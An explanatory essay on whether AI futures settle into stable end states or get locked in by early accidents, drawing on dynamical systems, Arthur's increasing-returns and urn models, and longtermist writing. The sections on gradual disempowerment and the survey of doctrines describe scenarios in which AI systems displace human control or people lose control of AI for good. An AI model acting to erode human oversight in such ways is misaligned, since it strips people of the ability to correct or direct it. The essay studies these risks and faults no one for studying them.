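# Do AI futures converge on stable end states, or get locked in by accident?

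## What attractors, path dependence and lock-in are

Researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how open its course is. Some expect its development to settle into one of a few stable end states, good or bad, largely regardless of what happens along the way. Others expect early choices and accidents to fix its course, just as nineteenth-century accidents fixed the layout of the typewriter keyboard, according to a well-known account. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that it is fairly likely that people alive now could have a lasting effect on how the future goes.

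Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time according to a rule. A *state* is a complete description of a system at one moment, such as the angle and speed of a swinging pendulum. A *trajectory* is the series of states a system passes through. An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, toward which the system moves from many starting points and to which it returns after small disturbances. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) gives a more exact definition, in which some neighbourhood surrounds the attractor and every trajectory that starts inside that neighbourhood converges to the attractor. An attractor can also be a steady cycle, such as one in which predator and prey numbers repeatedly rise and fall.

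An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which the system ends up at that attractor, much as a river's basin is the land that drains into it. A *shock* is a temporary disturbance that moves the system to another state without changing the rule of motion.

The terms *path dependence* and *lock-in* come mostly from economics. A process is path dependent if where it ends depends on the order of earlier events, not only on lasting conditions. Lock-in is a point after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely than before. Writers use both terms loosely, and some define them differently.

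### An equation with two end states

One short equation is enough to show how these ideas fit together:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

Here x is a single number describing the state, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. The number h stands for outside conditions, which hold steady unless something alters them. *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk, 2025) uses this equation, with an added timescale, as a rough model of parts of the climate system that can tip from one stable condition into another, such as the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon rainforest. In that version, x near −1 is the pre-industrial condition and x near +1 is the tipped one.

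When h is 0, x stays still where x − x³ equals 0, which happens at −1, 0 and +1. Everywhere else, x rises if x − x³ is positive and falls if it is negative. At x = 0.2, the expression equals 0.2 − 0.008 = 0.192, so x rises until it settles at +1. At x = −0.2, it equals −0.192, so x falls to −1. Above +1 it is negative, so x falls back. That makes −1 and +1 attractors. The slightest push sends x away from 0, and 0 is the boundary between the two basins. Every positive number lies in the basin of +1 and every negative number in the basin of −1.

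Suppose the system rests at +1 and a shock of −0.8 moves it to 0.2. It is still on the positive side, so it climbs back to +1. A shock of −1.2 would instead move it to −0.2, and it would then slide to −1 and stay there after the shock ended. The second shock is only 50% larger than the first, but its effect is permanent.

Unlike a shock, a change in h alters the rule itself. If h falls to −0.3, the upper attractor moves down to about 0.79 and the boundary moves up to about 0.34. A downward shock of 0.45 is then enough to push the system out, where before it took a shock of 1. As h falls further, the attractor and the boundary move closer together until they meet and vanish at −√(4/27), or about −0.385. *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (2021) gives the same limit on both sides, with two stable states only while h lies between −0.385 and +0.385. Beyond that range,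 every starting point leads to the one remaining attractor.

Restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state, an effect called *hysteresis*. At h = −0.4 the system settles near −1.16. When h returns to 0, the system moves to −1, not back to +1 where it began. Changing the conditions alone would bring it back only if h rose past +0.385.

### How accident and convergence fit together

The equation also shows how AI futures could both converge on stable end states and get locked in by accident. Suppose x starts at exactly 0, with h at 0, and a coin toss moves it by 0.01 up or down. The coin toss alone determines whether x ends at −1 or +1, but it can't create another end state. So if one person says that the end states are fixed and another says that accident settled the outcome, both can be right about the same system. They contradict each other only if the first means that there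 is just one end state and that every starting point leads to it.

The economic historian Paul David argues in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000) that historical events select one stable arrangement over another but do not make it stable. He even criticizes an ally, the economist Brian Arthur, for the phrase "lock-in by small historical events", because a hasty reader could think the events had created the stability.

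With more than one shock, the equation also shows path dependence in the strict sense, because the order of the shocks can determine where the system ends up. Suppose x starts at +1 and receives two shocks, one of −1.2 and one of +1.2, far enough apart for the system to settle in between. If the downward shock comes first, x falls into the lower basin and settles at −1. The upward shock then lifts it to 0.2, and it returns to +1. If the upward shock comes first, x jumps to 2.2 and drops back to +1. The downward shock then sends it into the lower basin, where it settles at −1 and stays.

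In *Path Dependence*, the political scientist Scott Page (2006) calls a process path-dependent only if the order of past events matters, as it does here. He uses "phat dependence" for processes in which past events matter but their order does not, which include some well-known urn models of technology adoption. David's definition is looser, and counts a random process as path-dependent if the effects of its history never fade. Neither definition requires the system to have a memory. In the equation above, the next change in x depends only on its current value, and history matters because it led to that value.

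Page adds that history can shape what happens along the way without shaping where things end. Page's example is the settlement of the American West. Whether farmers, ranchers, trappers or gold-seekers went first determined which regions filled up in a given year, but people from Ohio would probably have reached California eventually even without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill. By the same reasoning, a story about how luck put one AI company ahead in a particular year is weak evidence that luck determines where AI ends up.

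Path dependence differs from chaos, in which tiny differences at the start always grow. David complains that the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, prominent critics of path dependence, confused the two. In the two-basin equation, a tiny difference at the start usually doesn't change the end state. For example, 0.70 and 0.71 both lead to +1. Small accidents have large effects only near the boundary, so anyone who claims that a minor event fixed the course of a technology needs to give some reason to think that the course was near a boundary at the time.

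If random shocks never stop and can be any size, a run of them will eventually carry x across 0, and a later run will carry it back. In the long run, the share of time x spends near each attractor doesn't depend on where it started. David, following the physicists, calls such systems *ergodic*. The opening coin toss therefore matters only until the next crossing. But the expected wait for a crossing grows very steeply as shocks get smaller, and the difference between ten years and ten million matters a good deal to a civilisation.

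### How many basins, how wide, and how hard to leave

Asking whether AI futures "converge" therefore combines three questions with separate answers: how many basins there are, how wide each is, and how hard each is to leave.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes several views of the next million years and more, which differ on how many basins there are. Three of them imply that a single basin takes in nearly everything: humanity almost certainly goes extinct, competition drives intelligent life toward maximal reproduction, or moral reflection drives it toward one particular higher goal. A fourth holds that nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years, which implies that there are no deep basins. Finnveden and colleagues defend the view that people could stabilise many features of society for millions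 of years, in many different forms, so the outcome depends on what happens early. They claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all the mental work that people can do, would make this feasible, but allow that someone could reasonably argue that the single-basin views are more probable.

Morr and colleagues measure a basin's width by its *basin stability*, the probability that a starting point drawn from a given distribution leads to the attractor. This measure depends on where the system is likely to start. In the equation with h = 0, the basin of +1 has a stability of one half if x is equally likely to start anywhere between −2 and 2. If x is equally likely to start anywhere between −0.5 and 1.5, the same basin has a stability of three quarters. So a person who calls a good AI future "likely" because its basin is wide has already assumed something about which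 starting points are likely, and the conclusion may depend mostly on that assumption.

Ecologists had an older and more literal notion of a basin's width, which is roughly the length of the shortest line that runs through the attractor from one edge of the basin to the other. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021) traces this notion to the ecologist C. S. Holling.

Morr and colleagues define two measures of how hard a basin is to leave. The *minimal critical shock* is the smallest disturbance that could prevent a return to the attractor, and the *maximal non-critical shock* is the largest from which the system could still return. For the attractor at +1, the minimal critical shock is 1, while the maximal non-critical shock has no limit because an upward shock of any size would die away. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (2015) makes the general point that a basin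 can stretch to infinity in one direction and still offer little protection in another. Surviving very large shocks is therefore little evidence that a system's basin is hard to leave, unless some of those shocks pushed the system toward the edge.

The response to a small disturbance also gives only limited information. Near +1, with h = 0, any small deviation shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every half unit of time. That rate describes the attractor's immediate surroundings and is not enough to work out where the boundary lies.

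Nobody can compute any of these quantities for AI, because no one knows the equation or even which variables belong in it. Morr and colleagues also mostly assume a rule that does not itself change with time, and they warn that other cases need checking one by one. But AI changes the economy, the politics and the research that shape its own further development, as if x could move h. When Bdolach and colleagues included this kind of feedback for the climate, letting the tipping of one part warm or cool the whole planet, large chains of tipping became less probable, because the collapse of ocean currents lowers the average global temperature. It is easy to imagine the opposite result in another system.

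### Lock-in and persistent states

David uses "lock-in" as a vivid name for entering a basin of attraction. A system that has entered one can leave only if an outside force moves it or changes the underlying relationships. David's example of changed relationships is American telecommunications, where the arrival of microwave transmission in the 1950s undermined the existing regulatory regime and eventually helped create a different one.

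Finnveden and colleagues instead define lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has more than a trivial probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, though the observer still has to treat things like the weather as random.

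In the two-basin equation the definitions nearly coincide. If x starts at 0, and shocks never exceed 0.3 in size and come far apart, the two endings are equally likely at first. Once x has climbed past 0.3, no later shock can take it across the boundary, so only one ending remains. Lock-in has therefore happened well before x gets near +1. With a single basin, only one ending is possible from the start, so nothing gets locked in, however firmly the system settles.

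Finnveden and colleagues chose their definition over that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) describes lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". They ask for whom change must be impossible. If a society's rulers could change its values but have been built never to want to, it is unclear whether change is possible. They admit that their own definition also has a drawback, because it groups a society that rashly fixed its first idea of the good with one that thought for a long time, remains open to argument, and is merely unlikely to change its mind.

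It also covers cases without an attractor. In one of their examples, many independent groups send out waves of space settlement in different directions, after which global coordination becomes permanently impossible. Nothing pulls the settlers toward disunity, but they end up too far apart to reverse it.

In moral philosophy, Greaves and MacAskill describe a related idea in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They picture the history of the universe as a path through the space of all possible states of the world. They call a region of that space a *persistent state* if, once the world is in it, the expected time it stays there is extremely long. Their clearest example is human extinction. They also count humanity's continued existence, because they expect it to last a very long time. Their 2019 draft gives almost the same definition for the term "attractor state".

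The newer name is better because the definition covers only what happens after the world has entered the region, whereas an attractor must also draw in trajectories from outside. The equation dx/dt = 0 shows the difference. Under this rule x never changes by itself, so every state lasts but none is an attractor. If x is moved from 0.7 to 0.6, it stays at 0.6. Extinction is also permanent, but that does not mean a living species close to extinction will tend toward it. After a plague that killed half of humanity, the population might well recover.

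Lasting states can look like attractors even when nothing pulls societies towards them. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it should be expected to end up in one given enough time. With a yearly chance of one in a thousand, about 63 per cent of such societies would have entered within a thousand years, and over 99 per cent within five thousand. If there were two inescapable states, one with a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent and the other with 0.3 per cent, three quarters of all societies would end up in the second. An observer who saw only the final tally might conclude that something had pulled them there, when the only difference was that societies were three times as likely to enter the second state in any given year.

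## Claims that AI futures settle into good or bad states

Several writers claim that societies with advanced AI will end up in a particular kind of state, but they differ on why those societies would stay there. Some describe a *restoring force* that pushes a society back toward the state whenever it moves away. Others describe a *one-way door*, a change that nobody can undo, whether or not anything pushed society toward it. Still others mostly give a vivid description of the end state. Only a restoring force would make the state an attractor.

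### Breakdown, control and a third option

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, applies the word "attractor" to whole civilisations. In the filmed conversation *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022) and its sequel, he says that technology is increasing people's power to destroy as fast as their power to create. He thinks this makes two outcomes especially likely: chaotic breakdown, and the oppressive control that governments build up to prevent it.

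*AI and the Meta-Crisis* (Fernando, 2023) summarises the reasoning. Breakdown comes from what Schmachtenberger calls multipolar traps, in which each country or company does something harmful because it would otherwise lose to rivals who do. The race to build military AI is one example. Meanwhile, small groups gain access to weapons that once required the resources of a state. A government that wants to stop every such group has to watch everyone, and whoever runs the surveillance can use it for other purposes. The writer Benjamin Life, quoted in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, adds that the obvious cure for each failure drives society toward the other.

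The claim makes more sense as a description of societies between chaos and a police state, where a step away from one danger is a step toward the other. Taken literally, it sounds more like a cycle than two stable states, because if chaos reliably produced a police state and police states reliably fell apart into chaos, societies wouldn't stay in either. On the first reading, each outcome still needs its own reason to last. Total surveillance has one, because a system that can find terrorists can also find people who want to dismantle it. The case for lasting breakdown is weaker, since nothing in the argument explains why survivors wouldn't rebuild.

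The decades after the Second World War are also an obvious counterexample, since the world avoided both nuclear war and global dictatorship. According to Fernando, Schmachtenberger answers that the post-war system relied on fear of retaliation among a handful of states, and that such fear can't restrain thousands of small groups with drones or engineered viruses. He also thinks the growth and trade that helped keep the peace damaged the environment and left the world economy fragile. Much of this argument depends on whether small groups will be able to do that much harm, and whether defences improve as quickly as weapons.

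Schmachtenberger rejects handing control to a benevolent dictator, whether a wise person or an AI with good ethics. Any ruler has to hold on to power against rivals at home and abroad, and he argues that this pressure gradually makes benevolent rulers malevolent. This pull toward dystopia is the closest he comes to describing a restoring force.

The third attractor would avoid both failures. Life describes it as a civilisation that spreads power and wisdom widely and grows stronger under stress. Fernando lists some practical ideas, such as exposing polluters with satellite images and using AI to help large groups draft proposals that most of them can accept. Exposure might well weaken a multipolar trap, because it makes cheating easier to spot. But that doesn't explain what would return such a civilisation to this state if, say, a government took over the satellites. Life, an admirer, concedes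 that naming the basin "is not the same as living there". By October 2025, the announcement for the event *Co-Creating the Third Attractor* (2025) listed the term alongside "Game B", "Metamodern Society" and other names for a transformed future. So far, the third attractor is a description of a good end state, with some suggestions for getting closer to it.

### Losing influence through competition

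*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more detailed mechanism. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

They start from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because these institutions need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Even the cruellest regimes relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

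AI could end this dependence by doing nearly all work better and more cheaply. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't, and countries would face the same pressure in defence and administration. People would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make their replacement more likely. Kulveit and colleagues compare the resulting governments to oil states, which can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

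In the two-basin equation, this is a change in h rather than a shock. The conditions that keep society in its present state weaken, perhaps until that state no longer exists.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people might fail to reverse the process. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes them richer still. AI-run police could predict protests and stop them before they had any effect. Even a sensible remedy, such as taxing AI profits and sharing them out, could backfire, because citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for anything.

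In this account, competitive pressure pushes firms and countries back towards relying on AI, and the shift eventually becomes irreversible. Any firm or country that hands decisions back to people falls behind its competitors, and in time people lose the means to insist on regaining control. The pressure depends on AI replacing people in nearly every role, including as managers and guards, and on competition staying fierce. If the leading countries made a binding agreement to keep people in charge, none of them would fall behind the others by honouring it. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but expect most limits on AI to be only stopgaps, because the more a rule holds back those who follow it, the more they can gain by evading it.

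The end state is less definite. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose any say over where the economy goes. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford food even as the economy booms.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story includes only feedback that makes things worse. People would organise against AI and fight over it, and they would act on what they expected as well as on what had already happened. Jedlička compares this to a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour and withdraw their money. By the same logic, a widespread fear of disempowerment might provoke a backlash that prevents it. The "social singularity" of the title is a sudden break in social life that people's expectations of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrived.

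This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and spend much of their paper on how existing checks might fail. I think the disagreement is mostly about timing.

Strikes and votes work while employers and governments still need people, so early resistance could succeed even if the same resistance would fail later. Jedlička doesn't claim that conflict would restore the old order. It might lead to something entirely new.

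### Whether good values can compete

Even if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, competition could erode what those owners cared about. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) assumes that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI, and asks whether human values could still compete. In principle, AI systems could earn money and fight wars for their owners, who could then spend the proceeds on whatever they valued.

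Some kinds of competition hurt everyone who takes part. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so both have a reason to make a deal. Carlsmith is optimistic that many such deals will be possible, but rivals who don't want a deal worry him more. He discusses what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the *strategy-stealing assumption*, that good values carry no built-in disadvantage. Under this assumption, people with good values can copy whatever a ruthless rival does to gain resources, then put the resources to better use.

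Carlsmith's main counterexample is the "locust", an imaginary agent that wants only to grow and consume. A locust would burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to do something with the galaxy would refuse to burn it, and bargaining wouldn't help because the locust wants to burn things. Good agents might also refuse to lie or steal, or have to protect fragile human bodies.

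A small handicap in growth could matter a lot over time. Suppose locusts reinvest everything and grow by 3% a year, while everyone else spends a little on enjoying life and grows by 2.7%. If locusts start with 1% of all resources, they hold about 16% after a thousand years and about 78% after two thousand. Destroying half of what they own would delay them by only about 240 years. Under these assumptions, a world full of locusts is an attractor, and any world that starts with some locusts moves toward it. A world with none is also a resting point, but an unstable one, so a ban on locusts would have to hold forever.

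Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need something like such a ban, perhaps with limits on settling space or building up weapons, and this alarms him. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. The dilemma resembles Schmachtenberger's, since too little control lets the locusts win and too much could produce a tyranny.

The arithmetic also depends on growth continuing for thousands of years. If unclaimed resources ran out early and owners could easily defend what they had, the shares would stay as they happened to be at that point, even though nothing had drawn the world toward that result. Carlsmith often meets people who are confident that space warfare favours the defender, but he isn't. He is also unsure how bleak a locust world would be, because locusts would have to be clever enough to build spaceships, and they would be conscious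 if any sufficiently sophisticated mind is.

### Convergence on the good

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines whether people could reach an excellent future by deliberately looking for it, even if very few possible futures are excellent. In a similar way, only a tiny fraction of possible genomes would produce a working wing, but wings evolved more than once because natural selection kept rewarding flight. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought people could find such a future. They thought even a world dictator with time to reflect and superintelligent advisers would probably work out what is truly valuable and pursue it.

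Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that AI futures will settle into a good state. They set a high standard, a "mostly-great" future, which MacAskill (2025) defines in *Better Futures* as one with at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. They assume that very few possible futures would meet this standard, so to reach one, people would have to agree on a great many details and care enough to act on them.

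People already agree on a lot, which is one reason for optimism, but much of what they agree on, such as the value of health and prosperity, is useful for almost any purpose. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the agreement to break down once everyone has plenty of both. Someone who valued only pleasure might then aim for endless undifferentiated bliss, which would horrify someone who wanted people to have their wishes fulfilled. They compare moral reflection to a walk in which two people leave the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

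The spread of liberal values over the past few centuries is another reason for hope. But it might be a single historical episode that could have gone differently, for example if China had industrialised first. Or liberal societies may have done well because liberalism is an advantage in a modern economy, in which case the trend could stop when human labour loses its economic value.

A third hope is that very rich people will run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on others. The evidence for this so far is weak. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could spend about $800 billion a year without reducing their wealth, and that they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that.

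The central argument depends on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, good arguments could correct societies that had gone astray. But the truth might seem so alien that people would refuse to act on it, or would avoid learning it. If there are no such truths, people who start from different values and reflect in different ways have no reason to converge. Even two people who both wanted as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind should have them. There would then be many small basins, most of them poor outcomes by the standards of people in the others.

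Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument depends heavily on the assumption that few futures would achieve most of what matters. Someone who thinks a free, healthy and prosperous world would already do so could accept nearly everything they say about disagreement and still be optimistic.

### Partial agreement and trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly-great future is more likely to come about through trade. Perhaps only a minority, even as few as one person in a million, would reach the right moral view and care about acting on it. That minority could still get most of what it wanted by bargaining with people who wanted different things. For example, a majority with ordinary tastes might take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to a group that wanted to fill them with as much happiness as possible, so both would get nearly everything they wanted.

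Trade works less well when two groups want the same resources for different purposes. Two religious groups that want to devote the universe to worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Concentrated power is another obstacle, because a small ruling group might include nobody with the right view. Majority rule is also an obstacle if most people vote to ban something that only a minority values.

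Threats could do the most damage. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to torture animals unless Bob pays. Whether or not he pays, Bob is worse off for having met Alice. Even a few threats could spoil the future if they are carried out. Suppose 99% of resources go to good things and 1% to carrying out threats, and each unit spent on threats does a hundred times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The total is 99 minus 100, which is slightly worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked deeply into the problem, and that researchers hesitate to publish on it because publicity could make threats more likely.

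Trade can lead a society to a good outcome, but it doesn't keep it there without some means of enforcement. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to provide this by making contracts that nobody can break. The argument still affected MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, assuming that humanity survives, which rose from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%.

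### Viatopia as a stopping place

Aiming for a particular future may be a mistake if nobody yet knows what the best one looks like. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best outcome. Such a society would probably face a very low risk of catastrophe, allow many moral views, keep many futures open, and make big decisions carefully. One version is the "long reflection", a period in which people in a safe and stable world debate what a good life is before committing to anything. MacAskill compares viatopia to a good education, which is useful to a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life.

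Viatopia is defined as a state that leads somewhere good, but that doesn't show that a society with those four features would stay on course. MacAskill recognises this and makes it a design requirement that nobody could easily overturn viatopia, but he has yet to describe a force that would keep it stable.

The two-basin equation shows why a viatopia might be hard to maintain. The state from which both outcomes are easiest to reach is the unstable boundary at 0, and x stays near it only if constantly nudged back. The institutions of a viatopia would similarly have to undo every early move toward a permanent outcome, and know when to stop. If they were too weak, one faction could seize control, and if they were too strong, the viatopia itself would become permanent.

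### Societies that never settle

All of these writers consider futures in which society settles, or could settle, into a stable state, but it might never do so. Life on Earth has been evolving for billions of years without arriving at a fixed mix of species, though a few lineages have changed very little. Similarly, a civilisation might reach the limits of technology while its values kept changing. Even if attractors exist, history has only one starting point, which may lie outside all of their basins of attraction.

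Competition doesn't always produce a final winner. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each winner creates an opening for the next. A society that repeated the same cycle forever would still have converged in a sense, because a steady cycle can be an attractor, but a society where each round brought new competitors would not have converged.

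Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), sort experts into three groups by what they predict. The first expects whoever builds superintelligent AI first to dominate the world, because a small lead in AI research keeps growing. The second expects people to lose control of it for good and probably die out. The third, which includes many experts, expects less change, with AI taking over much of people's work while separate countries and a recognisable economy carry on. If this group is right, AI won't add any new end state. Amadori and colleagues also note a weakness in the first prediction. Whoever controlled the winning country's AI could stage a sudden coup, so the country's dominance over others might last even if its government did not.

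Finnveden and colleagues give the best reply to the idea of endless drift, which is that small yearly chances of entering a permanent state add up. For example, if the risk of extinction is 10% every century, the chance of surviving fifty centuries is about 0.5%. But the reply fails if the risk falls quickly enough. If it started at 10% and halved every century, the chance of never going extinct would be about 81%, and a civilisation could keep changing for as long as the universe could support it.

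## Models of increasing returns

In several accounts of the AI future, a small lead grows until nobody can overturn it. Economists have studied this process in the simpler case of competing technologies. A technology has *increasing returns* if each adopter makes it more attractive to the next. For example, when more typists know a keyboard layout, more offices buy it, which gives other typists a reason to learn it.

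The economist Alfred Marshall saw that if several firms each produce more cheaply as they grow, one of them will eventually take the whole market. But he couldn't say which, beyond "whichever firm first gets a good start", as Arthur (1983) recounts in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Arthur addressed this by adding the small events that give one competitor its start and following the competition one customer at a time. Kenneth Arrow (1994), in the *Foreword* to Arthur's collected papers, credits him with showing precisely which kinds of model have which implications.

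### Two kinds of adopter

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents the best-known version of the model. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it for good. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person values a technology at a base amount plus a bonus for everyone who has already adopted it.

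Suppose the bonus is 1 point per adopter. Before anyone has adopted either technology, A's fans value A 14.5 points more than B, and B's fans value B 4.5 points more than A. Once A is 5 adopters ahead, a B fan who chooses A gains 5 points in bonuses and loses only 4.5, so from then on everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow. A's fans have a stronger preference, so they don't switch to B until it is 15 adopters ahead.

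Between those two limits, everyone chooses their favourite, so each choice is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by 1. This is called a *random walk*, and the limits at +5 and −15 are called *absorbing barriers* because the walk stops when it reaches either one.

Since rises and falls are equally likely, A's lead averages zero over many histories. If A wins with probability p, then 5p − 15(1 − p) = 0, so p is 75%. The square of the lead grows by an average of 1 per adopter. It ends at 25 in three quarters of histories and at 225 in the rest, which averages to 75, so lock-in takes 75 adopters on average.

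A is also better for the group, since the average person would be 5 points better off if everyone used A than if everyone used B. Yet B still wins a quarter of the time, so the better option is more likely to win but not certain to.

The order of arrival can matter even when the people are the same. Suppose fifteen people prefer technology A and fifteen prefer B. If everyone in one group arrives first, all thirty choose that group's technology, but if the two groups alternate, each technology gets fifteen. Arthur defines "small events" as those outside an observer's knowledge, so he doesn't claim that the order is inherently random. An observer who knew exactly when everyone's old machine would break down could predict the winner.

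Without increasing returns, these accidents average out. If the bonus is zero, A's lead still fluctuates, but after 10,000 adopters the gap is typically only about 100, so the leader has 50.5% of the market. If popularity makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric power gets costlier because the best dam sites are taken, people turn to whichever technology is behind. In both cases, each technology's share approaches one half in practically every history.

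Accidents also matter less when one type of adopter is slightly more common. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical restatement, gives the formula for this case. If 52% of arrivals prefer B, A's chance of winning drops from 75% to 59%. If the barriers are also ten times as far out, at +50 and −150, A's chance falls below 2%, though it would still be 75% with equal numbers of each type. Chance therefore matters most when a small lead is enough to lock in the market, while a slight but lasting difference in demand nearly always determines the winner when lock-in requires a large lead.

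The subsidy needed to change the result also rises quickly. When A's lead has just reached 5, slightly more than half a point would persuade the next B fan to choose B. Fifty adopters later, the subsidy would have to exceed 50 points. Arthur concludes that a government with a clear favourite should support it at the start.

### Urns

Arthur's barriers are sharp, but in many markets popularity sways people gradually. The usual models for this are urns of coloured balls, which mathematicians have studied for more than a century (Mailler 2023, *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*).

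The simplest model is the *Pólya urn*, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour, then repeats this indefinitely. After two draws, the chances of having added two reds, two blacks, or one of each are all one third. After any number of draws, every possible number of added reds is equally likely, so red's share could settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, with no value more likely than another.

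The share lasts once it has settled, but it is not an attractor. If 70% of the balls are red, the next ball is red with a probability of 70%, so on average the share stays at 70%, and the same holds for any other percentage. The share settles only because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills. In an urn of 1,000 balls, one more changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

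Someone who sees only the draws cannot tell this urn from a coin whose bias was picked at random before the first toss. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves more generally that, for any model that explains success by talent, there is a model of self-reinforcing luck that predicts the same records of success over time.

The general urn adds a rule for how popularity affects choice. Let x be the share of people who already use A, and let f(x) be the chance that the next adopter joins them. After n adopters, the expected change in A's share is

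(f(x) − x) / (n + 1)

The share tends to rise where f(x) is greater than x and fall where f(x) is less than x, so it can settle only where the two are equal. Such a point is stable if the slope of f there is below 1, because f(x) is then less than x just above the point and greater than x just below it, and the share tends to return from both sides. If the slope is above 1, the share tends to move away from the point.

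In *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980) proved that if f never reaches 0 or 1, the share has some chance of ending at any fixed point where f has a slope below 1, and no chance of ending at one where the slope is above 1. Arthur and the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski independently developed the same kind of urn. In *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (1987), they applied it to chemical reactions, the location of industries and the choice of technology.

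*The Method of Generalized Urn Scheme* (Dosi and Kaniovski, 1993) describes two ways of choosing between technologies that lead to opposite results. Let x be the share of users who have technology A, and f(x) the probability that the next buyer chooses A. In the first, buyers ask three random users which technology they have and copy the majority. All three use A with probability x³, and exactly two do with probability 3x²(1 − x), so f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. In the second, buyers ask one random user and choose the other technology, so f(x) = 1 − x.

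| A's current share | Chance that the next ball or adopter is A: Pólya urn | Followers | Contrarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 80% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 40% |
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 20% |

With followers, f(x) equals x at 0, 1/2 and 1. The slope is 0 at both ends and 1.5 in the middle, so the two monopolies are attractors and 1/2 is the boundary between their basins. With contrarians, f(x) equals x only at 1/2, where the slope is −1. When f(x) equals x at only one point, the final share is the same in every history. Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1987) analyse this case in *Limit Theorems for Proportions of Balls in a Generalized Urn Scheme*.

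A market can move toward monopoly very slowly. If A has 60% of 1,000 adopters and everyone is a follower, A's expected path reaches 90% only when there are about 43,000 adopters. Such a market could look stably divided for years. Contrarians even out the shares much faster, cutting A's share from 60% to 51% by the time the market has slightly more than tripled.

In both cases, luck matters mostly at the beginning. A few chance choices could still put B ahead if A has six of the first ten adopters, but almost certainly not if A has 600 of the first 1,000. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) shows that in the limit of a very large market, a process that starts with a fixed fraction of the balls already in the urn follows a single predictable path.

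### What weakens lock-in

In Arthur's basic model, the bonus for popularity grows without limit. Arthur points out that if it levels off, both technologies can survive. In the example with barriers at +5 and −15, suppose each technology's total bonus stops at 4 points. B's fans need more than 4.5 points to change their minds, so they never do, and neither do A's. If the bonus stops at 10 points, A's fans still never choose B, but B's fans start choosing A if it gets 5 adopters ahead before B has its sixth. That happens in about 21% of histories. In the rest, the two technologies share the market permanently.

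Converters, which let users of one system benefit from the other, reduce the advantage of a lead. Suppose a converter gives users of each technology 80% of the bonus from the other's adopters, with no limit on the total. A's lead then counts for only a fifth as much, so the barriers move out to +23 and −73 and the average wait rises from 75 adopters to about 1,700. One technology still wins eventually, unless the converter is perfect. But the longer wait leaves more time for new inventions or lasting differences in demand to change the outcome.

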